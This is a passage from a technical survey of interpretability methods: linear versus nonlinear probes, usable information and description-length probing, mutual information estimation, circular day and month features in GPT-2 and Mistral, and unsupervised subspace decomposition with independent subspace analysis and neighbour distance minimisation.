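The same paper also tested stronger decoders on activations from Qwen3-4B. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from a standard sparse autoencoder, whose encoder works in a single step, raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with an encoder that selected one feature at a time and subtracted its contribution, but 0.132 with one that revised all features together over 16 steps. All three autoencoders explained about 99.9% of the variance. Each learned its own dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

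### Three causes of a gap between probes

One reason a nonlinear probe may outperform a linear one is that h can depend nonlinearly on the feature's value. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, as used in Newton's law of gravitation. If the distance is uniform between 0 and 1, an affine decoder recovers the distance with an R² of 0.94, while a square root recovers it exactly. The gap disappears if the analyst chooses the squared distance as the feature, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that either choice is objectively more natural.

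Interference can produce a gap even when the encoding is linear, as with h = f₁ − f₂ and the days of the week. In these cases the nonlinear decoder removes the contributions of other features.

The probe may also compute the property itself. Suppose a layer stores two independent fair bits in separate neurons, so that h = (f₁, f₂), and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The XOR has zero covariance with each bit, so the best affine decoder has an R² of 0. Two ReLUs recover it exactly:

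XOR = ReLU(f₁ − f₂) + ReLU(f₂ − f₁).

The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is as large as it can be, even though the layer has no superposition and the network may never have computed the XOR. From a layer with 100 such bits, a nonlinear probe could recover all 4,950 pairwise XORs.

The linear score can help identify the cause. Under the additive model, a feature that is uncorrelated with the others and has a non-zero direction always shifts the average activation, so a linear probe recovers at least a little of its variance. The XOR doesn't shift the average, so a linear R² of zero alongside a high nonlinear score suggests a cause other than interference. These scores don't show whether the network or the nonlinear probe computed the property.

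### Black and white, mine and yours

An XOR also explains the probe results for OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes recovered the board state with high accuracy and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". With the colour labels, non-linear probes reached 98.7% accuracy. The best linear probe reached 75%, not far above the 61.8% from always guessing the most common state for each square and move. With the ownership labels, linear probes scored at least 90.9% in every layer.

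A non-linear probe can compute a stone's colour as the XOR of its ownership and the parity of the move (odd for black, even for white). If the probes did this, errors in reading ownership would carry over to colour. Consistent with this, the non-linear colour probe was less accurate than the linear ownership probe in every layer.

Other evidence suggests that the network itself uses ownership. Some attention heads attended only to one player's moves. When the researchers added ownership directions to the activations to change a stone's owner, the predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the altered board. These edits gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for edits based on a nonlinear probe and 2.72 without an edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained nearly the same ownership scores and found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer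 model.

The original linear probes failed because of their labels, so a failed linear probe does not rule out a linear encoding of closely related features. Finding the right labels took an insight about the game, and the right labels for a language model may be much less obvious.

### Concentric codes

Some codes are hard to decode even with ordinary non-linear probes. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and has to store the sequence in a single activation vector. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

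The researchers tested three accounts of how the networks stored the tokens. For each account, they edited the part of the activation vector that should hold a given token and checked whether the network produced the correspondingly changed sequence:

| Account of the code | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
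| One subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| One scale for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

In the small networks, a token has the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and its position determines only the scale. The sequence c, a, b might become roughly c + 0.1a + 0.01b, where each letter stands for a token's vector. The network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it as the next input, and removes its contribution, which leaves the next token with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onion representations, because the network peels off one layer at a time. When the edit could not learn how scale depends on position, its accuracy at width 64 fell to 21%.

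At this width, a linear probe and an ordinary non-linear probe that read all positions at once both failed. A probe that decoded the tokens in order, removing each one before decoding the next, was 98% accurate. A non-linear probe's failure is therefore not strong evidence that information is missing, since a different kind of decoder may still recover it.

Csordás and colleagues call the code non-linear because no linear subspace isolates one position. But it nearly fits the additive model if each combination of token and position counts as a feature. The activation vector is then a sum of feature vectors, and those for the same token in different positions are nearly parallel and differ mainly in length. The choice of features therefore determines whether the code is non-linear or linear with extreme overlap.

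The edits do not identify a unique code either, because at width 1,024, both subspace accounts and the scale account predicted their effects well. Only the smallest networks relied on scale alone, and the task suits such a code because it requires the tokens in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this.

### Accounting for decoder power

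Since a more powerful decoder can recover more, its score means little without a statement of what it could compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition of information. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, each of which outputs a probability distribution for the label Y. The usable information in the activations X is the amount by which access to X reduces the lowest achievable log loss:

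I_V(X → Y) = min E[−log q(Y)] − min E[−log q(Y | X)],

where both minima are over predictors q in V, and the predictors in the first term ignore X.

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is R² times the variance of Y, up to a constant factor. For the XOR of two fair bits, logistic regression obtains 0 bits of usable information, while a small ReLU network obtains the full 1 bit.

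Calling a family of predictors "linear" does not specify it precisely enough. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, linear predictors with Gaussian errors explain only a third of the variance of each day. But a linear classifier that outputs probabilities for the seven days can obtain all log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, because it can separate each day from the rest.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans but makes the plans much easier to predict. Similarly, if a later layer computes the XOR of two bits and stores it along its own direction, the information available to logistic regression rises from 0 to 1 bit. Applying one family of predictors to successive layers can therefore show which properties the network makes easier to read.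 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information.

Usable information restricts the family of decoders but does not penalize complex decoders within it. Voita and Titov (2020) add such a penalty in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because its predictions make the labels less surprising, but the receiver also needs the probe.

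One version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | hₙ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to describe the change from α to β. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

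The online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode and decode the next block, retraining as more labels arrive. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the message longer.

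Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and to their control task, which assigns random labels to words. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the first layer of ELMo, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones. The difference was much clearer in the variational code length, which was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

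On ELMo's input embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). These embeddings identify each word but ignore its context, which suits the random labels because they depend only on the word. The real labels still had a shorter code, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random labels. The online code gave similar results. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

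Description length penalises memorisation heavily but simple computation very little. If a layer stores 100 bits and the label is the XOR of two of them, specifying the pair takes only about 12 bits, so a short code would not show that the network computed the XOR.

A more direct check is to train the non-linear probe only on the outputs of linear probes for the features it may be combining. For Othello, these would be ownership and the parity of the move. If it predicts colour as well as a non-linear probe trained on the full activation vector, the results give no reason to think that the layer encodes colour separately.

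## What does mutual information detect?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect structure that the covariance misses, and its definition involves no decoder. But it doesn't depend on the form of the relationship, so it can't show whether a layer encodes a property linearly. It is more useful for studying how the coordinates of an activation vector depend on each other, and Engels and colleagues used it this way to search for circular representations of days, months and years.

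### Definitions and the Gaussian formula

The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) measures the uncertainty about X in bits. The mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

For continuous variables, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums. If X and Y are independent, the ratio in brackets is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

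Total correlation extends this to any number of variables:

T(X₁, …, Xₘ) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ).

In *Estimating Mutual Information*, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger call total correlation "redundancy" and show that it can be broken down in stages, for example T(X, Y, Z) = I((X, Y); Z) + I(X; Y). If a layer consists of independent blocks, its total correlation is therefore the sum of the blocks' total correlations.

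For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²),

which gives 0.21 bits at r = 0.5 and 1.20 bits at r = 0.9. For Gaussian vectors, the same expression is summed over the canonical correlations. The total correlation of m Gaussian variables is −½ log₂ det R, where R is their correlation matrix. Covariance captures all the dependence in Gaussian data, so mutual information adds nothing there. Its advantage lies in other distributions. If x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y = x², the correlation is zero although x determines y completely.

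### Distance correlation and kernel measures

Two other measures also reach zero only under independence, and neither requires an estimate of the density. Distance correlation starts from the distances between all pairs of observations of X. From each entry in this table of distances, the analyst subtracts the averages of its row and column and adds the overall average, which gives a matrix A. The same steps for Y give B. Then

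dCor² = mean(AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ) / √[mean(Aᵢⱼ²) × mean(Bᵢⱼ²)].

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces distances with similarities, usually exp(−|x − x′|²/2s²), centres them in the same way and averages the products. Its value depends on the chosen width s.

These measures can rank the strength of two relationships differently. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, the two coordinates of each plane are uncorrelated at every rotation. With the first axis along a feature direction, the distance correlation between the coordinates is 0.56 in the triangle plane and 0.31 in the heptagon plane. Mutual information is higher in the heptagon plane, at 1.95 bits compared with 0.92 for the triangle. It is high because the heptagon's first coordinate narrows the seven days to one or two. The distance correlation is lower because points that are close on one axis are often far apart on the other.

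All three measures detect structure that the covariance does not capture. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the example would score zero on all three at every rotation.

### Why mutual information cannot show linearity

Suppose that smooth invertible functions turn X into X′ and Y into Y′. Each function stretches or compresses the density by a factor, its Jacobian, which we can call J_X and J_Y. The densities become

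p′(x′, y′) = p(x, y)J_XJ_Y, p′(x′) = p(x)J_X and p′(y′) = p(y)J_Y.

The factors cancel in p′(x′, y′)/(p′(x′)p′(y′)), so the mutual information stays the same. It also stays the same for discrete variables, because an invertible function only relabels their values.

If f is a property and h the activation vector, then I(f; h) = I(f; φ(h)) for every invertible φ. A layer that stores f along a straight line has the same mutual information with f as a layer that scrambles it beyond the reach of any practical decoder. The day plane illustrates this:

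| Property | Best affine R² | Mutual information with h |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of the day's angle | 1 | 2.81 bits |
| Number of the day, from 1 to 7 | 0.66 | 2.81 bits |
| Whether the day is Monday | 0.33 | 0.59 bits |

Each value in the last column is the full entropy of the property. Moving the 21 activation vectors to any other 21 distinct points would change the R² values but not the last column. Usable information can depend on where the points are because it restricts the decoder. Distance correlation partly reflects the form of the relationship, since a value of 1 requires Y to be a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of X, but a lower value could mean either a noisy linear relationship or a precise non-linear one.

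The invariance applies only to functions that act on each variable separately. Rotating the activation space mixes the coordinates, which changes the dependence between them. In the example, a typical hidden rotation gives each neuron 21 distinct values, so any one neuron identifies the input. The total correlation of the four neurons is then 3 log₂ 21 = 13.2 bits. It drops to 0.92 + 1.95 = 2.87 bits when the axes lie in the two planes at the best angles. Some methods find subspaces by searching for rotations that lower this dependence.

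### Estimating it from samples

Analysts rarely know the distribution and must estimate mutual information from N samples. The simplest method divides each variable into bins and applies the formula to the counts. Kraskov and colleagues developed a method based on nearest neighbours, now known as KSG:

1. For each sample (xᵢ, yᵢ), find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in x and in y.
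2. Count the samples that are closer than this in x alone (nₓ) and in y alone (n_y).
3. Average over the samples to get I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. When X and Y are strongly dependent, samples that are close in x are also close in y, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. The method gave good results on some data sets of fewer than 30 points. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that the estimate converges to the true value.

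Mutual information estimates can converge extremely slowly in high dimensions. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of samples and D is the total number of dimensions of X and Y. At that rate, halving the bias takes 2^D times as many samples. This is 32 times as many for five dimensions, and 2⁴⁰⁹⁷ times as many if one variable is a single number and the other is an activation vector of width 4,096.

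Strong dependence is also hard to measure. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) showed that the KSG estimate for two variables cannot exceed about ln N nats with N samples, because the neighbor counts it uses cannot fall below a minimum. With 1,000 samples, the limit is about 10 bits, however strong the true relationship is. A related limit applies to any method that returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that, with at least 96% probability, such a bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 47 bits with a million samples. The bound must be this low because the samples cannot rule out a very similar distribution with much less mutual information.

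Neural estimators train a network T(x, y), called a critic, to give higher scores to real pairs than to randomly matched ones. One of them, MINE, maximises the Donsker–Varadhan bound,

I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_random[exp T].

Rare, very large values can dominate the second term, which makes the estimate unstable. SMILE reduces the instability by limiting the range of T. InfoNCE uses a different bound that cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size (7 bits for batches of 128).

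Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman tested several estimators in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025). On Gaussian data, SMILE and InfoNCE estimates stayed close to the true mutual information until InfoNCE reached its ceiling. After random networks had transformed both variables, every estimator gave values that were too low. The researchers argue that the number of samples needed depends on how many dimensions X and Y share, rather than how many are recorded. On synthetic data with 500 recorded dimensions but low-dimensional shared structure, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure includes re-estimating on subsets of the data, since an estimate that drifts with sample size is probably biased.

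Methods that count shared dimensions can miscount when clusters form a ring, as the days of the week do. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) raises the dimension of the critic until the estimated information stops growing. This gave too high a dimension for eight clusters on a ring, and the paper conjectures that the critic had fitted each cluster separately.

Most of these problems are milder for a labelled property with few values. The mutual information between the day and the activations cannot exceed 2.81 bits, far below the ceilings above. Repeated points, however, cause trouble for nearest-neighbour methods. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) notes that duplicates produce distances of zero and entropy estimates of minus infinity. The 21 points in the example repeat constantly, so the right method there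 is to count them.

### Infinite and constant values

The mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers is often infinite or constant. If x is uniform and y = x, dividing both into n equal bins gives a mutual information of log₂ n bits, which grows without limit as the bins shrink. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) extends this argument to continuous functions of continuous inputs, and hence to networks without noise. An earlier proof in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) covers tanh and leaky ReLU networks with almost any weights. When the true value is infinite, a finite estimate mostly reflects the estimator and the data set.

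If n inputs are equally likely and each produces a different activation, the mutual information between the inputs and activations is log₂ n bits. Training a tanh network does not change this. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that estimated mutual information by dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins. The estimate fell during a long "compression" phase of training. Because the true value was constant, this decline must have come from activations bunching together in the same bins.

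Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, found that estimates for a noise-free autoencoder kept rising during training, but became meaningful after they added Gaussian noise to its features. For a Gaussian signal, noise with a hundredth of the signal's standard deviation gives 6.6 bits, and noise with a thousandth gives 10.0.

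### Separability and mixture

Engels and colleagues used the dependence between coordinates to define when a multi-dimensional feature is really several simpler ones. A feature with vector value f is reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

1. Separable: a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
2. Mixture: on a share of the inputs b is zero, which confines the feature to fewer dimensions, and on the remaining inputs b is not zero.

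Latitude and longitude could form a separable feature, since a text may specify both but they describe different things. Dog breed could be a mixture, with one direction for each breed and only one breed active at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced them with two measures of degree. The separability index is

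S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations,

and the ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]), over all v and c.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, or around a hyperplane in higher dimensions. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index. Despite its name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate.

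In two dimensions, the procedure rescales the points, tries 1,000 angles and estimates the mutual information at each on a 40 × 40 grid. Gradient descent finds the band for the mixture index, with ε = 0.1. In tests on synthetic features, the band held 64% of a mixture's points but only 18% of an irreducible feature's. The grid inflates the separability index in small samples. Even when the variables are independent and spread over all 1,600 cells, the grid adds about 0.11 bits with 10,000 points and more with fewer points, so rare features will tend to look harder to separate.

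Kraskov and colleagues earlier rotated pairs of signals to minimise mutual information in eight-electrode heartbeat recordings from a pregnant woman. Total correlation fell from 1.78 to 1.16 nats, but two components dominated by the mother's heartbeat remained strongly dependent. They expected this because any oscillation involves at least two dependent components. A circle in activation space is hard to separate into independent components for the same reason.

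### Testing the triangle and the heptagon

At most angles, the three triangle points have three different values on each axis. Each coordinate then identifies the point, and the mutual information is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. It is lowest when two points share a value on one axis, for example with a equal to 1, −½ and −½ and b equal to 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The entropy of a falls to 0.92 bits while b still identifies the point, so

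I(a; b) = 0.92 + 1.58 − 1.58 = 0.92 bits.

At the best angle, six of the heptagon's seven points form three pairs that share a coordinate on one axis. The entropy of that coordinate is (1/7) log₂ 7 + (6/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.95 bits. The other coordinate still identifies the day, so the minimum mutual information is also 1.95 bits.

Neither plane is separable, so dependence alone does not distinguish a set of exclusive features from a circle. The mixture index does separate the two planes. A line can pass through two of the three triangle points, which gives 2/3, but through only two of the seven days, which gives 2/7. The same calculations for other shapes show how the indices behave:

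| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Regular 12-sided polygon | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Continuous circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |

Four seasons at the corners of a square would count as separable, because rotating the square by 45 degrees gives two independent on/off coordinates. The Gaussian cloud has the lowest mixture index although it is fully separable, so neither index is enough alone. The circle's infinite value is another case of a noiseless continuous relationship, and a grid would make it finite.

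Even together, the indices cannot show whether the day plane holds seven exclusive features or one angle. For any finite set of points, a line through two of them satisfies the mixture formula exactly, but the share of points on that line shrinks as the number of points grows. The mixture index therefore distinguishes a few exclusive features from many, but gives similar values for many exclusive features on a ring and for a circle.

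### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

A language model's layer has too many possible planes to test them all. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to choose candidates, because a sparse dictionary should represent a circle with many columns spread around it. Their search had three steps:

1. Group dictionary columns that point in similar directions.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only the columns in that group, and skip inputs that activate none of them.
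3. Plot the reconstructions along their leading principal axes, or compute the two indices in several of these planes.

As a check, they made artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, and the search recovered both almost exactly.

For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary columns from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about 500 of the groups by eye. Three groups formed circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. Ranked by S × (1 − M), these groups came 9th, 28th and 15th. When the researchers combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. They had found the circles by eye before scoring them, so the ranks are evidence that the indices can shorten a search, but they don't establish that a high score identifies a meaningful feature. The researchers could not explain why they found so few interpretable examples among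 the other high-scoring groups.

Mistral 7B had 65,536 dictionary columns per layer, too many for the same grouping method, so the researchers linked each column to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected set of columns as a group. They inspected roughly 2,000 of the about 2,700 groups in layer 8 and found circles of days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. Related words also appeared in sensible places on the circles, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

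If an autoencoder found the ten features in the example's two planes, this grouping would link the days into a full ring, because neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. It would leave the triangle features isolated, because their cosines are −0.5. Grouping by similar directions can therefore miss a block whose features point in very different directions.

### Modular arithmetic with days and months

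To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked for sums such as "Two days from Monday is". They used every starting day with durations of one to seven days, and every starting month with durations of one to twelve months:

| Model | Correct, days | Correct, months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

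GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so finding a circle does not show that a model can use it for this task.

For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the starting day's position to the day's point on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. Because the edit removed all other variation at that position, it shows the circle is sufficient for much of the effect, but the model may normally use other information too.

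They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

The autoencoder's plane, which was found without labels, also worked. The measure is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative result means a stronger edit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted circle reached −2.58 and the autoencoder's plane reached −2.01. When applied to layer 6, the layer-8 circle had almost no effect (0.03) while the layer-8 plane still reached −2.32, so the plane was more robust across these two layers.

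The day Mistral gives as its answer also lies on a circle. Ordinary principal components did not reveal this circle, which became visible at layer 25 only after a regression removed the contributions of the starting day and the duration.

### Is a circle linear?

Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. They extend the additive model to

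h = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ,

where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or a few dimensions, and the columns of Vᵢ span its subspace. Different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They proved that the number of such features can still grow exponentially with the width of the layer, although the exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension.

In the note for Anthropic, Olah requires features to grow stronger by scaling, which restricts the shape further. Each point on the circle must lie on a ray from the origin, so a stronger or weaker "Tuesday" keeps the same angle. As the strength varies, the circle traces out part of a cone. Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in GPT-2, where the first principal component tracked intensity and the circle appeared in the second and third. Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature, so a linear probe or an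 added vector can work for a single day even if the model's feature is the whole circle.

A linear decoder (an affine map) can exactly recover the cosine and sine of a point's angle on the circle, but not the angle itself, which requires an inverse trigonometric function.

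## How can blocks be found without labels?

Engels and colleagues searched for circles one plane at a time, using a sparse autoencoder to find candidate planes. Other methods divide a whole layer into blocks at once and need only recorded activations. Many different divisions can reproduce the same activations, so each method relies on an assumption about real blocks, such as that blocks vary independently, that the features inside a block exclude each other, or that few blocks are active on any input.

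### Independent subspace analysis

Researchers in signal processing studied this problem before it arose for language models. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) allows each source to have more than one dimension. The analyst first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, after which only a rotation remains to be found. ISA splits the rotated coordinates into parts y₁ to y_S and looks for the rotation that minimises the dependence between parts,

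I(y₁; …; y_S) = T(all coordinates) − Σₛ T(coordinates of part s),

where T is the total correlation. As *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* points out, the first term alone is the objective of ICA, while the second rewards dependence inside each part. This suggests a shortcut, which is to run ICA and then group the coordinates that are still dependent. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact. Even without a guarantee it can work well, and *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* notes that general ISA algorithms sometimes do worse.

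When the number of subspaces is unknown, *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) merges ICA components greedily and uses description length to choose the number. ISA finds subspaces but not the feature directions within them. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* states that the data determine each source only up to a rotation within its own subspace.

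### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2025) developed a related method for language models in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They argue that superposition depends more on mutual exclusiveness than on sparsity. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a", so a layer loses little by overlapping the directions for different previous words. But the previous word and the topic of the text occur in many combinations, so overlap between their directions would cause interference. A layer might therefore give each group of mutually exclusive features its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

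Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), looks for such subspaces as follows:

1. Apply a rotation R to the activation vectors and cut the rotated coordinates into small parts of equal size.
2. For each input and each part, find the other input whose coordinates in that part are closest.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten these distances, averaged over inputs and added up over parts.
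4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two parts, divide it by their combined number of dimensions, and merge pairs that exceed a threshold.
5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

If a part contains only one group of mutually exclusive features, its activations lie along a few lines, one per feature, so every point has close neighbours. If a part mixes two groups, its activations include all the combinations of features from both, so the points are more spread out.

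NDM can also be justified without assuming exclusive features. The average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour can be used to estimate entropy. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole vector unchanged, so lowering the sum of the parts' entropies lowers the total correlation between them, as in ISA. *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) had already used such distances for ISA. This justification applies to NDM only loosely, because the entropy estimate multiplies each logarithm by the dimension of the part, while NDM uses the distances themselves, with no logarithm or weight.

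Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20. In each group, one random feature took a value between 0 and 1 on 75% of inputs, and no feature was active on the rest. After training, the two groups occupied perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, with overlapping feature directions inside each. NDM started with six two-dimensional parts and merged them into two six-dimensional ones, each containing one group. Each part also included an unused dimension, because NDM assigns every dimension to a part, so a part can be larger than the block it contains.

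In a test with four groups, the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 for parts that belonged together and below 0.03 for all others, so the merging threshold was easy to set. With 160 or 400 features, the rotation sometimes got stuck and left a few parts mixed. In toy networks with two groups, the groups were rarely active together when each was inactive on 75% of inputs, and their directions overlapped instead of forming orthogonal blocks. Orthogonality is therefore a more plausible assumption for properties that every word has, such as its position, than for rare topics.

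### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

Nobody knows the true blocks of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier research had traced how GPT-2 Small finds the answer. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced one part of the activation vector with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with the names in a different order, and measured the effect on the answer. If a part corresponds to one variable, changing that variable should affect the answer mostly through that part.

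They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For S parts with effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S ΣᵢΔᵢ),

which is 0 if all effects are equal and close to 1 if a single part has the whole effect. For the starting year of the war, one 64-dimensional part lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points and the next strongest by 5, which gives 0.72. A division could score well just by having one huge part, so the researchers also computed G after dividing each effect by the part's dimension and by its variance. The average covers all three versions on five tests, while the other columns show the raw version on two of the tests:

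| How the layer was divided | Average | Previous word | Subject's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PCA, smallest parts get the most variance | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest parts get the least variance | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Original neurons | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

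The researchers chose NDM's settings on these same tests, which inflates its score. But they did the same for the autoencoder clusters, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings scored above 0.56, so selection probably doesn't explain the difference. The source of the activations mattered more. Recording them on OpenWebText instead of the more varied MiniPile lowered the best score to 0.61.

The researchers interpreted each part by looking for inputs that produce similar activations in it. Of the eleven parts after GPT-2's fifth layer, one encoded the previous word, another encoded the position in the text, and a third encoded the topic. Five encoded slightly different versions of the most recent words, and two had no clear interpretation.

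The merging rule makes such redundancy less surprising. The best threshold was 0.04 nats per dimension, so two parts with 128 dimensions each stay separate unless they share more than about 10 nats (15 bits) of information. This is almost enough to specify one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. NDM's parts are less dependent than those of the original neurons, but they can still be far from independent.

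For two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used prompts that contradict facts the model has learned. For example, a prompt might say that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field of his prize. Qwen repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced a single 256-dimensional part with its value from a prompt about an invented person, Qwen always repeated the false answer, as it did when they replaced the whole vector. Disrupting the false statement through the same part had no effect. A 64-dimensional part showed the reverse pattern. The other ways of dividing the layer mostly gave parts that affected both the use of learned facts and the use of the prompt's false statement. The researchers don't know the underlying circuits, so they caution that a part may carry a supporting signal, such as the fact that a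 name occurs twice, rather than the learned fact itself.

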